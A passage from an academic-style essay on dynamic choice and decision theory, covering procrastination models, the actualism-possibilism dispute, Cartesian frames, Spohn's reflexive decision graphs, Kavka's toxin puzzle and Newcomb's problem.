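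The prediction can also make someone overcorrect. In another of their examples, a student has a weekend to write a paper. It will be worth 12 to her if she writes it on Friday night and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, but she would miss sport on television, a loss of 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Without a bias she would write it on Saturday. Her bias halves any benefit or loss still to come, and the paper's benefit comes after the weekend. On Friday, writing on Saturday still looks best to her, at 9 − 4 = 5. But she foresees that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, which is worth 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 to her on Friday. Writing at once is worth 6 − 3 = 3, so she writes a worse paper on Friday night.

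### What the sophisticated agent leaves out

Her strategy in these examples is a list of what she would do on each date if she had not yet done the job. The entry for the third Saturday depends on the costs from then on and on what she would expect to do on the fourth. Nothing she decides, promises or resolves on the first Saturday affects it. An earlier self can influence a later one only by doing the job before the later one can. O'Donoghue and Rabin build this in by assuming that a person who waits cannot commit herself to a later date. The sophisticated agent's model therefore represents her later preferences accurately but leaves out any effect that deciding now might have on what she does later.

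The assumption fits some people better than others. O'Donoghue and Rabin take Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that people foresee their lapses, since nobody who expected to behave well would want fewer options. They also note that people repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow. People seem to be partly naive and partly sophisticated.

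McClennen argues for resolute choice on the grounds that sophisticated agents do worse because they don't trust themselves. A resolute agent with the coupon decides on the first Saturday to wait for the last film, and she waits. The obvious objection concerns the third Saturday, when a film worth 8 is showing and the last one seems worth only 6.5 to her. If her plan gives her no reason to wait, sticking to it is irrational by that Saturday's standards. If keeping to her plan is worth more than 1.5 to her, waiting is best for her, but a sophisticated agent who knew she had the same preference would predict that she would wait, and would wait too.

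The objection shows that the two approaches give the same advice once the sophisticated agent's model includes the effect of planning, but it does not show that planning has no effect. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the further question of whether an agent can give herself a reason merely by forming an intention. In the puzzle, she wins a prize if she intends to drink something unpleasant that she will later have no reason to drink.

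### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers came to the same problem by asking what people ought to do when they will not do their best. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that she will soon give as a job talk. He is able to write good comments, but if he agrees he will never get round to it. Holly Smith devised the case in 1978, and a version by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter in 1986 became the best known. The numbers here are only illustrative:

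| What he does | What the student gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the comments | A first-rate job | 10 |
| Declines, so she asks someone else | A second-rate job | 6 |
| Agrees and does not write them | No job | 0 |

Actualists value each act by what would happen if he performed it. Agreeing would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 6, so on their view he ought to decline. Possibilists say he ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to him over the rest of his life. That course is to agree and write, so he ought to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) points out that the two sides disagree about which of the things he is able to do count as options, but need not disagree about what he is able to do.

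Both sides usually assume that there is a fact about what he would do if he agreed. If there is only a probability *p* that he would write, agreeing has an expected value of 10*p*, which beats declining when *p* is above 0.6. Some philosophers think that a free agent's future must be open, and *Probabilism* develops an alternative to both views that allows for an open future.

The main difficulty for possibilism is that someone who follows its advice can bring about the worst outcome. Procrastinate agrees to write, as possibilism says he ought, but he never does, and the student gets nothing. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a conditional duty to decline given that he will not write. Critics add that a friend who knew him well would tell him to decline. Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false, as it is for a child who always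 does the opposite of what he is told.

Christopher Woodard's example of a nervous flyer is much closer to the class fee. She would benefit from a trip, but if she buys the ticket she will not board the plane. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy it. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, treats the flyer and the professor alike, because both control what they will do later. On that view, the flyer should buy the ticket, and someone who is going to skip the class should still pay for it. This is hard to accept as advice about money, even if it correctly identifies what the person would do at her best.

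Jackson and Pargetter drew an unusual conclusion from actualism: Procrastinate ought to say no if his options are saying yes and saying no, but he ought to say yes and write if his options are whole courses of action. He cannot do both. In a passage that the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, so he would have had no duty to say no. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) stresses that they are separating the value of an option from the choice of which options to compare. The drawbacks are that he can have a duty to do two things together without a duty to do the first of them, and that he still needs to know what to tell the student.

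An intermediate view, securitism, counts as options only what the agent can now secure. Jordan Howard Sobel wrote in 1976 about the lives an agent can secure, and Douglas Portmore later introduced securitism as a distinct position. Imagine two versions of Procrastinate, neither of whom will write the comments. The first would write them on Tuesday if he firmly resolved to do so tonight, but he will not make that resolution. The second would fail on Tuesday whatever he resolved tonight. Securitists say that the first should make the resolution and agree to write the comments, and that the second should decline. The forecast is the same for both, so it does not settle on its own what they should do.

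Smith showed in 1978 that the point applies even to acts at a single moment. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt the traffic. If we assume she will change lanes, she should accelerate, to disrupt the traffic less. If we assume she will not accelerate, she should stay in her lane. Following both recommendations would drive her into the back of the truck. The mistake is to hold one of her acts fixed while advising her on the other, although she controls both now.

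### Does predicting one's failure excuse it?

Possibilists complain that actualism excuses people too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to the student only because he is unreliable, whereas a conscientious colleague would have had that duty. The encyclopedia also describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. Actualists have to say he ought to kill the one, although he could kill nobody.

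Part of the complaint rests on a confusion about timing. If Procrastinate has already agreed, actualists and possibilists alike will tell him on Tuesday to write the comments, because writing is then better than not writing. His prediction that he won't write is no excuse at that point. It matters only to whether he should agree tonight, and how much it should count depends on why it is true. If he won't write merely because he won't bother to make a resolution that would work, he is deciding not to help and treating that decision as a prediction. If no resolution of his would last until Tuesday, the prediction is information about how agreeing will affect the student, and he would be wrong to ignore it.

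Securitism makes the same distinction, so it escapes the charge only when a present resolution would work. The less control a man has over his later conduct, the less securitists ask of him now, and they would still advise a murderer with no such control to kill one person. Timmerman, who defends a hybrid view with the philosopher Yishai Cohen, deals with such cases by separating two senses of "ought". In the practical sense, which takes a person's failings into account, she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself doing something worse later, though the act is still wrong. This seems the best answer to the charge, because it lets people plan around their faults without treating those faults as permission to do wrong.

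Possibilism can also be too lenient. Andy could play video games or read Peter Singer's work tonight, and either way he could give money to charity tomorrow, but he will give it only if he reads. Possibilists permit him to play video games because doing so is part of one of the best courses of action open to him, even though he will then give nothing. Planning around one's faults can include trying to correct them, but an agent who leaves her faults out of the model has no reason to try.

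### Moving a choice into the environment

Cartesian frames let us state exactly how much control an agent loses when she starts to predict one of her own choices. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of outcomes as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of acts open to the agent, and E is the set of states her environment might be in. The function · gives an outcome *a* · *e* for each act *a* and state *e*. One can draw a frame as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state.

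Suppose that the person with the fee could choose tonight for both evenings, and that nothing else made any difference. Her environment would have a single state, and the frame would be:

| Her act | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Pay and go | Attends |
| Pay and skip | Fee wasted |
| Don't pay | Fee saved |

Garrabrant (2020), in slides also called *Cartesian Frames*, says an agent can ensure a set of outcomes if at least one row lies entirely inside that set. Each row here contains a single outcome, so she can ensure any of the three.

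Externalising moves part of her choice into the environment. The first step is to sort her acts into groups by what she does tonight. "Pay and go" and "pay and skip" form one group, and "don't pay" forms another on its own. Call this set of groups B. The next step is to list every function *q* that picks one act from each group. Each *q* is a complete description of what next week's self would do after either choice tonight. There are two of them here, because she has something left to decide only if she pays. In the new frame she chooses a group *b* from B, the environment supplies both *q* and *e*, and the outcome is

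*b* ⋄ (*q*, *e*) = *q*(*b*) · *e*

As a table, this is:

| Tonight | Next week's self would go | Next week's self would skip |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Attends | Fee wasted |
| Don't pay | Fee saved | Fee saved |

Tonight's self picks the row and next week's self picks the column. No row now contains only "attends", so she can no longer ensure that she attends. She can no longer ensure that she wastes the fee either. She can still ensure that she saves the fee by not paying it. That is now also the only way she can ensure that she does not waste it, whereas before she could also have done so by paying and going.

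A sophisticated agent then deletes the columns that she thinks will not occur, a step Garrabrant and colleagues call assuming. If she expects to skip, she can only choose between wasting the fee and saving it. An actualist describes Procrastinate's choice in the same way. Committing deletes rows and keeps all the columns. If she could commit to attending whenever she pays, the original table would lose the row for paying and skipping, and she could still ensure that she attends. A resolute agent claims she can do this by planning alone. The theory cannot settle whether she is right, because it is built on the premise that an agent can freely choose any act in her frame.

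The externalised frame also loses the difference between bad luck and reluctance. Suppose that the bus to the class may not run. The table now has four columns, one for each combination of whether her later self is willing to go and whether the bus runs. She attends only if she has paid, is willing to go and finds the bus running, so the three columns in which she is unwilling or the bus does not run are identical. The theory treats frames that differ only in duplicate columns as equivalent. Once we merge the duplicates, a missing bus and a preference for the sofa are the same state of her environment.

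Ensuring an outcome allows no exceptions. If a later self would skip even one time in a thousand, the agent can no more ensure attendance than if that self would always skip. Garrabrant illustrates this with an agent who chooses whether to carry an umbrella. If we add a state in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born, the agent no longer controls anything, because Garrabrant defines control as being able to both ensure and prevent something. Probabilities would make the requirement less strict, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave them for later work.

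Garrabrant also proves a result that resembles the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In his sense, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of her acts, she can adopt a policy of doing one if the fact holds and the other if it doesn't. If the environment has at least one state, no fact can be both observable and controllable in the same frame. For example, if she controls whether she attends, she cannot also make her choice depend on whether she attends. The theorem limits what she can base her act on but doesn't restrict her probabilities.

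### Distrust that confirms itself

The later selves in the externalised table only go or skip. But later selves also make predictions, so a prediction can be self-fulfilling. Suppose someone is learning the violin. She loses 1 unit of utility by practising tonight and gains 1.5 units from it only if she practises again tomorrow, because otherwise she forgets what she has learned. She therefore expects a net gain of 0.5 from practising tonight if she predicts that she will practise tomorrow, and a loss of 1 if she predicts that she won't. Tomorrow's self will do the same calculation about the day after.

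Game theorists call a pattern of choices an equilibrium if each player does as well as possible given what the others do. Her selves have two simple equilibria. In the first, she practises every night because she expects to keep it up, and in the second, she never practises because she expects never to. None of her selves is biased toward the present, and in both equilibria they all predict each other correctly. All of them would prefer the first equilibrium. Jamison and Wegener write in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice* (2009) that models of intertemporal choice as a game between selves typically have a good equilibrium and a bad one.

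She cannot leave the bad equilibrium by forecasting more accurately, because her forecast is already correct. She has to change what her later selves will do or how burdensome practising is. If *p* is the probability that she practises tomorrow, practising tonight is worthwhile when 1.5*p* > 1, which means *p* must be above two-thirds.

One way out is to commit to playing on a single later date. If she books a lesson for Friday that she cannot cancel, she knows she will play on Friday. That makes it worth practising on Thursday, and therefore on Wednesday, and so on back to tonight. The same backward reasoning that ruined the coupon now helps her. She will need to book another lesson before the first one takes place.

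She can also make practising easier by shortening the sessions. If she estimates *p* at one-third from her record, a full session is not worth it. A short session that maintains the skill at a disutility of 0.4 is worth it whenever *p* is above 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. After a few weeks of short sessions she has a better record, and if her later selves treat it as evidence of what she will do, she can go back to full ones.

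When each self is tempted, the good equilibrium usually depends on the threat that giving in now will lead later selves to give in too. For example, a smoker gets 2 in pleasure from a day's smoking, loses 3 in health later, and gives the future half weight. To her, smoking today looks worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while smoking on any later day looks worth ½ × (2 − 3) = −0.5. She wants to smoke today and abstain starting tomorrow, but tomorrow she will want to delay abstaining by another day. If she believes that smoking today would lead her to smoke on the next ten days as well, she abstains, because the gain of 0.5 would bring a loss of 5. If she thinks that today's choice won't affect her later ones, she smokes.

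Jamison and Wegener mention alcoholics who convince themselves that a single drink will ruin them. The belief helps them refuse because it exaggerates the consequences of each drink. But it is fragile, because after someone gives in, everyone concerned would do better if the next day's self overlooked the lapse and started again. A smoker who expects to be so forgiving has lost her reason to abstain today.

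Jamison and Wegener propose that people literally treat their future selves as other people. They cite brain-imaging studies in which imagining one's own future engaged much the same areas as working out what others think. In a 2008 study by Wegener and colleagues, activity around one of these areas fell as rewards became more distant, and it fell more in people who discounted the future more heavily. Jamison and Wegener acknowledge that the area has other functions, so the activity does not prove that participants were working out what their future selves would think. The comparison with other people also understates how much a person can influence her later selves. She can leave them habits, bookings and the memory of having decided, which gives her more influence over them than she has over a stranger, or than a designer may have over a successor whose reasoning nobody can check.

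## Decision graphs that include the act of deciding

Spohn's reflexive decision theory includes a variable for the act of deciding. This lets it distinguish between someone who will miss next week's class because there is no bus and someone who would rather stay home, which a forecast of attendance alone cannot do. Spohn developed the theory in *Dependency Equilibria* (2003) and refined it in the 2012 paper that gave reflexive models their place in the dispute over causal decision theory.

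Adding the new variable led Spohn to change his mind about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses between taking one box and taking two. He had been what he calls "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but he now argues that a causal decision theorist who includes the act of deciding in the graph should take only one box.

### Action, occurrence and decision nodes

Besides action nodes, Spohn's graphs contain occurrence nodes and decision nodes. An occurrence node stands for anything else that may happen, such as the bus running, and the agent can influence it only indirectly, if at all. A decision node is a variable whose value is the state of mind (beliefs, desires, intention) that produces an act. Most decision theorists use "decision node" for what Spohn calls an action node, and he thinks this usage has hidden the difference between deciding and acting.

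He requires every action node to have exactly one parent, which must be a decision node, and every decision node to have at least one action node as a child. In the class example, one decision node leads to her paying tonight and another leads to her setting out next week. Only a decision node can be a parent of setting out, so the bus is a parent of a separate occurrence node, whether she arrives. Tiredness influences next week's decision node, so reluctance enters the graph at a different point from bad luck.

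Each value of next week's decision node is a whole decision model, not just "go" or "skip". It includes the acts she would then be choosing among, the probabilities she would then have and the utilities she would then assign. If she will later have to decide whether to enrol for a second term, next week's model contains a decision node of its own, and each value of that node is again a decision model. The nesting stops at the last decision node, whose values are basic models that contain no further decision nodes.

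Spohn arrives at decision nodes by asking what a plan can depend on. Suppose he has lost his glasses. The best plan would be to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. An agent can make her act depend on a fact only if she learns it in time. So her act depends directly on her state of mind when she acts, and the rest of the world affects the act by influencing that state.

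Spohn thinks this also removes much of the difference between choosing a later act and predicting it. If she predicts that she will set out unless she is tired, because setting out will then seem best to her, her prediction is very much like a conditional intention. Behaviour outside her rational control counts as an occurrence, like the bus, though he admits that this draws a sharp line where there is no sharp psychological difference.

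Spohn deliberately leaves open three possibilities. One decision may settle several acts, as when someone plans a whole day. A decision may come long before its act, as when a family chooses in January where to spend August. And a decision may have effects that don't pass through any act, because people reveal their intentions in their faces, gestures and emotions. Spohn writes that his whole argument "stands and falls with this possibility".

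### Deleting a node

To compare a graph that includes the act of deciding with one that doesn't, Spohn needs a rule for removing a variable. This rule, called reduction, deletes the variable from the causal graph and redraws the arrows so that the graph still fits the probabilities of the remaining variables. Pearl's sprinkler graph illustrates the two main cases.

In the chain case, the deleted node lies between a cause and its effect. If we delete wetness, we draw arrows directly from rain and from the sprinkler to slipperiness.

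In the common-cause case, the deleted node influences two others. If we delete the season, rain and sprinkler are still correlated, and nothing left in the graph explains why. Spohn's rule is to draw an arrow from whichever comes earlier to whichever comes later. If the rain comes first, the arrow runs from rain to sprinkler, with the probability

P(sprinkler | rain) = Σ P(season | rain) × P(sprinkler | season)

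summed over the seasons. Rain doesn't switch sprinklers on. The arrow records only that both once had a parent in the graph.

A rarer case arises when a discount and her keenness both influence whether she pays for the class, and her keenness also influences whether she goes. If we delete keenness, we have to add an arrow from the discount to going, because among people who paid, those with a discount needed less keenness to pay and so are less likely to go.

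Spohn proves that the probabilities left after deleting a variable always fit the redrawn graph, except that some of its arrows may be unnecessary if the original probabilities happened to cancel out. The proof matters most for interpreting a graph that has already been drawn. Every graph leaves variables out, so an arrow may represent a direct influence, a chain through a missing variable, or a missing common cause, and one can't tell which without more information.

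### How a model can contain the agent who holds it

A reflexive model describes the agent at the time of its first decision node, when she is about to decide. Spohn takes from Eells the condition that she then knows her own mind. If δ₀ is the decision situation she is actually in, the self-knowledge condition is

P(δ₀) = 1

She may not have foreseen being in that situation, and she may forget it later, but she knows it while she decides.

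This seems to start a regress. The reflexive model is supposed to represent her present state of mind, but it also contains that state. If the two were the same, the model would contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. Spohn replies that when someone reflects on her state of mind, she reflects on only a part of the whole reflexive state. This part, the situation δ₀, is the model that remains after deleting the first decision node. It contains the acts, the occurrences, the utilities and any later decision nodes, but not her present deciding or her knowledge of it. The full model adds only her belief that she is in δ₀ and whatever follows from that belief, including the probabilities of her present acts.

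He obtains the smaller model by a truncated reduction, which combines reduction with truncation:

1. Delete the first decision node, and keep every arrow that did not touch it.
2. Draw an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children.
3. Draw an arrow from each act it produced to each of its other effects, even if the effect came before the act.
4. Delete all arrows into those acts.

In ordinary reduction, arrows always run forward in time. Spohn's third step drops this rule because the fourth step would otherwise treat similar cases differently. Suppose that a decision shows in someone's face both before and after she acts. If arrows could only run forward, the fourth step would keep the arrow from the act to the later expression but delete the arrow from the earlier expression to the act. Yet both links come from the decision, regardless of their timing. Spohn therefore draws both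 arrows out of the act, so both links survive.

If an arrow in the smaller model runs backwards in time, the deleted node must therefore have been a common cause, since deleting any other kind of node could not have left that arrow. Here the deleted node is the decision, which caused both the earlier event and the act. The arrow from the act to the event reflects this shared cause and does not imply that the act changes the past.

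### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 illustrates the method. A scientist offers someone money if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on the scan, not on whether she drinks. She would gladly be ill for the money, but she can see that by noon the scan will be over and she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't intend to.

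The graph that omits the act of deciding has one arrow from drinking to illness and another from the scan to the reward. No path connects drinking to the scan, so the only effect of drinking is illness.

The first way to add a decision node is to place it just before noon, with an arrow to drinking. The scan is then over before she decides, and refusing is still best. The second is to place it before midnight, with arrows to the scan and to drinking, so that her decision is a common cause of the scan result and the act. A truncated reduction of this second graph gives the original graph plus an arrow from drinking at noon back to the scan at midnight.

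Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on the position of the node. Let the reward be worth 10,000 and the illness cost 1,000, and let the scanner be right 95 per cent of the time. Someone who has decided to drink then gets the reward with probability 0.95, and someone who has decided not to gets it with probability 0.05. The expected values are:

| Decided before midnight | Drinks at noon | Does not drink |
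|---|---|---|
| To drink | 8,500 | 9,500 |
| Not to drink | −500 | 500 |

If she decides late, the scan is over, so she compares two entries in the same row. Not drinking is better by 1,000 in both rows, whatever the chance of the reward. If she decides early and will carry out her decision, deciding to drink is better by 8,000 (8,500 against 500), and it would still be better with any scanner that is right more than 55 per cent of the time.

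The most attractive entry is 9,500, for deciding to drink and then not drinking. Spohn denies that she can aim at it. If she leaves open the slightest possibility of reconsidering tomorrow, or even hopes that she will be physically unable to swallow the toxin, she does not intend to drink it, and the scanner would correctly report that. She can't plan to get 9,500, though she may end up with it if she sincerely tries to drink and physically can't.

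### What the smaller model keeps

The smaller model, which replaces her deciding with a backward arrow, gives the same advice as the model with an early decision. If she always does what she has decided, drinking shows for certain that she had decided to drink. The probability of the reward is 0.95 if she drinks and 0.05 if she doesn't, so the expected values are again 8,500 for drinking and 500 for not drinking.

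The self-knowledge condition creates a technical difficulty, which Spohn mentions in a footnote. If she is certain that she has decided to drink, and certain to do as she has decided, then not drinking has probability 0, and any probability conditional on not drinking is undefined. He suggests giving the excluded acts small positive probabilities and letting these shrink towards 0. This works as long as acts always follow decisions, because the two figures then stay at 0.95 and 0.05 throughout.

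It stops working if people can fail to carry out their decisions. Suppose that someone who decides to drink the toxin can't get it down one time in ten, and that someone who decides not to drink never does. If she initially thought both decisions equally likely, then not drinking is good evidence that she decided against it, and is worth about 1,300. If she was initially 99 per cent sure that she would decide to drink, then not drinking probably means that she decided to drink but couldn't get the toxin down. She has probably received the reward anyway, so not drinking is worth about 8,700, more than the 8,500 for drinking.

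The ranking of the acts now depends on how likely she thought each decision was, which is the information that the truncated reduction removes. The ranking of the decisions is much more stable. Deciding to drink is worth 9,500 − 900 = 8,600, because she is ill only nine times in ten, and deciding not to is still worth 500. The smaller model is therefore a safe substitute only when acts almost always follow decisions. Otherwise she needs the decision node, because without it she can't distinguish a refusal she decided on from a failure to swallow.

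### Newcomb's problem

In the problem that Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he guessed that she would take only that box, and nothing if he guessed that she would take both. In Spohn's version, the predictor is right about 95 per cent of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

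The graph that omits the act of deciding has arrows to her winnings from both her choice and the prediction, but no arrow between those two. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, so causal decision theorists usually recommend it.

Spohn's reflexive graph adds a decision node that comes before the prediction and influences both the prediction and the agent's choice. A truncated reduction deletes this node and leaves an arrow running from the choice back to the prediction. If the predictor is 95% accurate, deciding on one box has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000, and deciding on two has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $51,000. The predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time for deciding on one box to have the higher expected value.

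The usual defence of taking both boxes is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and a rational person can't help that. Spohn accepted this defence for more than twenty years before it began to sound self-pitying to him. He finds it especially weak when the problem is repeated. Suppose a rational person faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days. According to the usual argument, she will take both on the last day, and the predictor will foresee this. Nothing she does on the ninety-ninth day can affect what happens on the last, so she will take both on that day too, and so on back to the first. She ends with $100,000, whereas someone who always took one box could have had $100 million. If taking one box is rational on a single occasion, the same backward reasoning supports taking one box every day.

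### Eells's rival graph

Eells had put a decision node into Newcomb's problem two decades earlier and concluded that the agent should take both boxes. He reasoned that if the prediction and the choice are correlated although neither causes the other, then they must have a common cause, by a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Eells placed this cause further back than Spohn does. Some earlier factor X, perhaps a trait of character, influences both the prediction and the agent's state of mind, and her state of mind then produces her choice.

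X can affect her choice only through her state of mind, so Eells's argument from self-knowledge applies. If δ₀ is her actual decision situation, then

P(million | takes one, δ₀) = P(million | takes both, δ₀) = P(million | δ₀)

Because δ₀ screens off the choice from the prediction, both options have the same chance of the million given δ₀, and taking both boxes adds $1,000. Eells could therefore recommend taking both boxes while remaining an evidential decision theorist.

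Screening off can't explain why Eells and Spohn disagree, however, because the same equations hold in Spohn's graph. There, the agent's decision causes both the prediction and her choice, so once she knows her decision, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. An agent who holds her decision fixed and compares the two acts should take both boxes on either graph. Spohn concludes that she should take one box because he compares the two decisions instead. He acknowledges that a decision and the corresponding act can differ in expected utility, and claims that a rational agent then maximises the expected utility of the decision.

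In Spohn's graph, a different decision would change the prediction, whereas in Eells's it would change neither X nor the prediction. Truncated reduction preserves this difference. Eells's decision node affects only the choice, so deleting it leaves no arrow between the choice and the prediction.

Spohn tests this on an old example about smoking. In Eells's structure, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone who wants to smoke should do so, because abstaining would not remove the gene. In Spohn's structure, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that does not involve smoking. He concludes that a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

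That conclusion is harder to accept than the one about the toxin. Someone who has the desire is already at risk, and giving up cigarettes deprives her of a pleasure without making her any safer. Spohn's advice helps only if she can choose whether to have the desire. A decision node combines beliefs, desires and an intention, and people have far more control over what they intend than over what they want. The toxin case suits the theory better because the scanner detects an intention.

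The special treatment of the decision node also needs a defence. In the sprinkler graph, suppose someone turns the sprinkler on before anyone knows whether it will rain. If we truncate the graph and then delete the season, no arrow connects the sprinkler with the rain, which is right. If we delete the season and then truncate, an arrow from the sprinkler to the rain remains, and turning the sprinkler on looks like a way to prevent rain. Spohn uses the second order, but only for the agent's own decision. He can justify this exception only if deciding is something the agent does, so that whatever follows from her decision counts as her influence on the world. He disagrees with other causal decision theorists about where that influence begins.

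In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger also defends taking one box but doesn't think this requires reflexive graphs. He adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal network and claims the result is more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story.

### Whether one can decide in advance

Everything so far assumes that the person offered the toxin can settle before midnight whether she will drink it. A natural objection is that she can't, because at noon she will still be free to refuse, and her decision from the night before will be only advice from an earlier self.

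Spohn presents this dispute as a dialogue in his 2003 paper. His sceptic says she could decide again at noon and would be better off. His proponent agrees that she could but denies that she should, because her decision included not reopening the question, and otherwise it would not have been a decision and would not have earned her the money. The sceptic says the real decision always comes just before the act. The proponent replies that people often just carry out what they decided long ago. When the sceptic answers that they do so only because they would decide the same way again, or because thinking again is too much trouble, the proponent asks whether those are the only reasons. Here the sceptic has the stronger argument, since the toxin case is unusual in that thinking again is easy and would change the result.

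Spohn argues more carefully, from the agent's point of view. A woman may sincerely promise to marry and then, two weeks later, decide just as firmly not to. An observer can say she decided twice. But she could not have expected the second decision while making the first, because someone who expects to decide later has not yet decided. This is why each action node has only one decision node as its parent.

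The argument shows how the matter must look to someone who has decided, but not that she is able to decide. If she reopens the question at noon, she is at a new decision node, the scan is over, and refusing is better by 1,000. Spohn accepts this. He has established only that if she can make a decision tonight that will last until noon, she should make it. He calls the ability to keep to a decision "commitment power", and thinks that some situations require more of it than others. Ulysses would need a superhuman amount to resist the Sirens, so he is right to have himself tied to the mast. Drinking the toxin takes some courage, and leaving $1,000 behind takes very little.

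Spohn also distinguishes sophisticated from resolute choice by the position of the decision node. A sophisticated agent predicts tomorrow's decision but leaves it for tomorrow, whereas a resolute agent makes it tonight. He suggests that an agent may choose between the two by comparing their expected utilities. But the decision nodes in each of his graphs have fixed positions, so, as he acknowledges, none of the graphs represents the choice of when to decide. A later University of Konstanz project, *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*, lists this choice among its topics under the name "commissive rationality".

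Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn than the toxin puzzle. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for a decision before midnight, but in Newcomb's problem someone may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, after the predictor has finished. For the decision node to come before the prediction, she must have been committed to one box all along without ever having considered it. Spohn concedes that this sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account, though he insists that it is the only weak part. He compares the commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people have long held without ever asking themselves the question.

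The comparison helps less than it seems to, because a person's unconsidered opinion about polar bears follows from her other beliefs. Her unconsidered commitment to one box is supposed to follow from her being rational, and whether a rational person takes one box is the question in dispute. The result also depends on what the predictor thinks rational people do. In Spohn's account, the predictor has watched the agent behave rationally for years and infers what such an agent will do. She puts the million in the box if she thinks that rational people take only that one, but leaves it empty if, like most decision theorists, she thinks that they take both. Spohn was more cautious in 2003, when he wrote that an agent may picture the situation his way but that he could not say she should, because nobody knows how the predictor works.

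### The missing decision rule

The toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem each need only one decision node. Once the agent has deleted that node, a basic model remains, and she can maximise expected utility in the usual way. The class example needs two decision nodes, one for tonight and one for next week. Spohn had no general rule for models with several decision nodes, and wrote in 2012, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows".

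Part of the procedure is clear. Each situation at the last decision node is a basic model, so the agent can reason backwards from there as in sophisticated choice, except that a decision may now settle several acts at once. The rest is less clear because her later self may differ from her in any way. By next week she may have learned or forgotten something, or come to want different things. If her preference for the sofa next week comes from learning that the teacher is bad, she should probably plan around it in good conscience. If it comes from a dull afternoon at work, she may want to prevent it. A rule that only predicts her preference treats both cases the same.

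In his funding proposal *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn objects that the existing rules break a person up into stages that each pursue their own interest. He thinks that a rational person tries to bring her different points of view together by ranking them. Learning and education usually improve a person's point of view, forgetting usually worsens it, addiction and brainwashing damage it, and ageing may improve or worsen it. The ranking is her own, and Spohn claims no objective standard for it. In *Strategic Rationality*, he likewise makes practical deliberation depend on which possible later situations she regards as superior or inferior.

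Ranking the two selves supplies what a forecast of next week's choice leaves out, but it is unclear whose ranking should count. Tonight's self does the ranking, and next week's self might reverse it. Someone who has come to love wine may look down on her earlier indifference, while her earlier self would have called the change a bad habit. Spohn mentions becoming a connoisseur as a neglected case of this kind.

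The German Research Foundation (DFG) has supported this work through two projects. DFG's *Reflexive Rationality* describes one on dynamic choice that ran from 2011 to 2016, and DFG's *Reflexive Decision and Game Theory* describes a larger one that began in 2019. The larger project also covers games. Spohn argues that the players' states of mind can be a common cause of their acts, which can make the acts probabilistically dependent even though neither influences the other. He calls the resulting patterns of play dependency equilibria.

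*Reflective choice* (Spohn, July 2025) proposes a new decision rule for cases where both beliefs and preferences may change. Spohn argues that neither the usual method of picking the best strategy nor sophisticated choice gives an adequate general answer in such cases. The rule addresses the gap he had admitted in 2012. A rule for choosing among decision situations can't settle the older difficulty about the boxes, which concerns whether an early decision exists at all.

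A better rule would also have to work with whatever the decision nodes contain. In principle, each value of a decision node is a complete model of what someone believes and wants. But in the worked examples, the node for the toxin has only two values, deciding to drink and deciding not to, and the graph leaves out everything else about the person's mind.

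## What is lost when a brain is modelled as a single node

Spohn's two-valued node for the toxin drinker's mind is a drastic simplification, and many models of later selves simplify at least as much. A coarse node represents a complicated system, such as a brain, using only a few values and no memory. Like a node for rain that treats every day alike, it has the same probability of taking each value every time, whatever value it took last time. In the class fee case, leaving out memory is enough to change which option is best in the model.

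### When a coarse node loses nothing

Let X be the complete state of someone's brain at the moment she acts. A coarse node has the value f(X), where f is a rule that sorts complete states into a few kinds. For the class, f might sort them into "inclined to go" and "inclined to stay at home". An enormous number of brain states share each value, so the node's value omits the differences between them.

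*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a richer model, in which an internal state comes between an agent's observations and its actions. If that state doesn't depend on history, it depends only on the current observation. A coarse node treats a person much as one would treat a simple device such as a thermostat, in which each internal state leads to one of a small number of actions.

Let A be the act that follows, and Y the later acts and outcomes that matter to the decision. The coarse node loses nothing that matters if it meets the sufficiency condition:

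P(Y | A, X) = P(Y | A, f(X))

The condition means that once someone knows the coarse value and the act, a complete scan of the brain would not change any of her probabilities for Y. Whether it holds depends on what Y includes. For example, a teacher putting out chairs needs to know only who is coming tonight, while someone setting the price of a year's membership needs to know who will still be coming in March.

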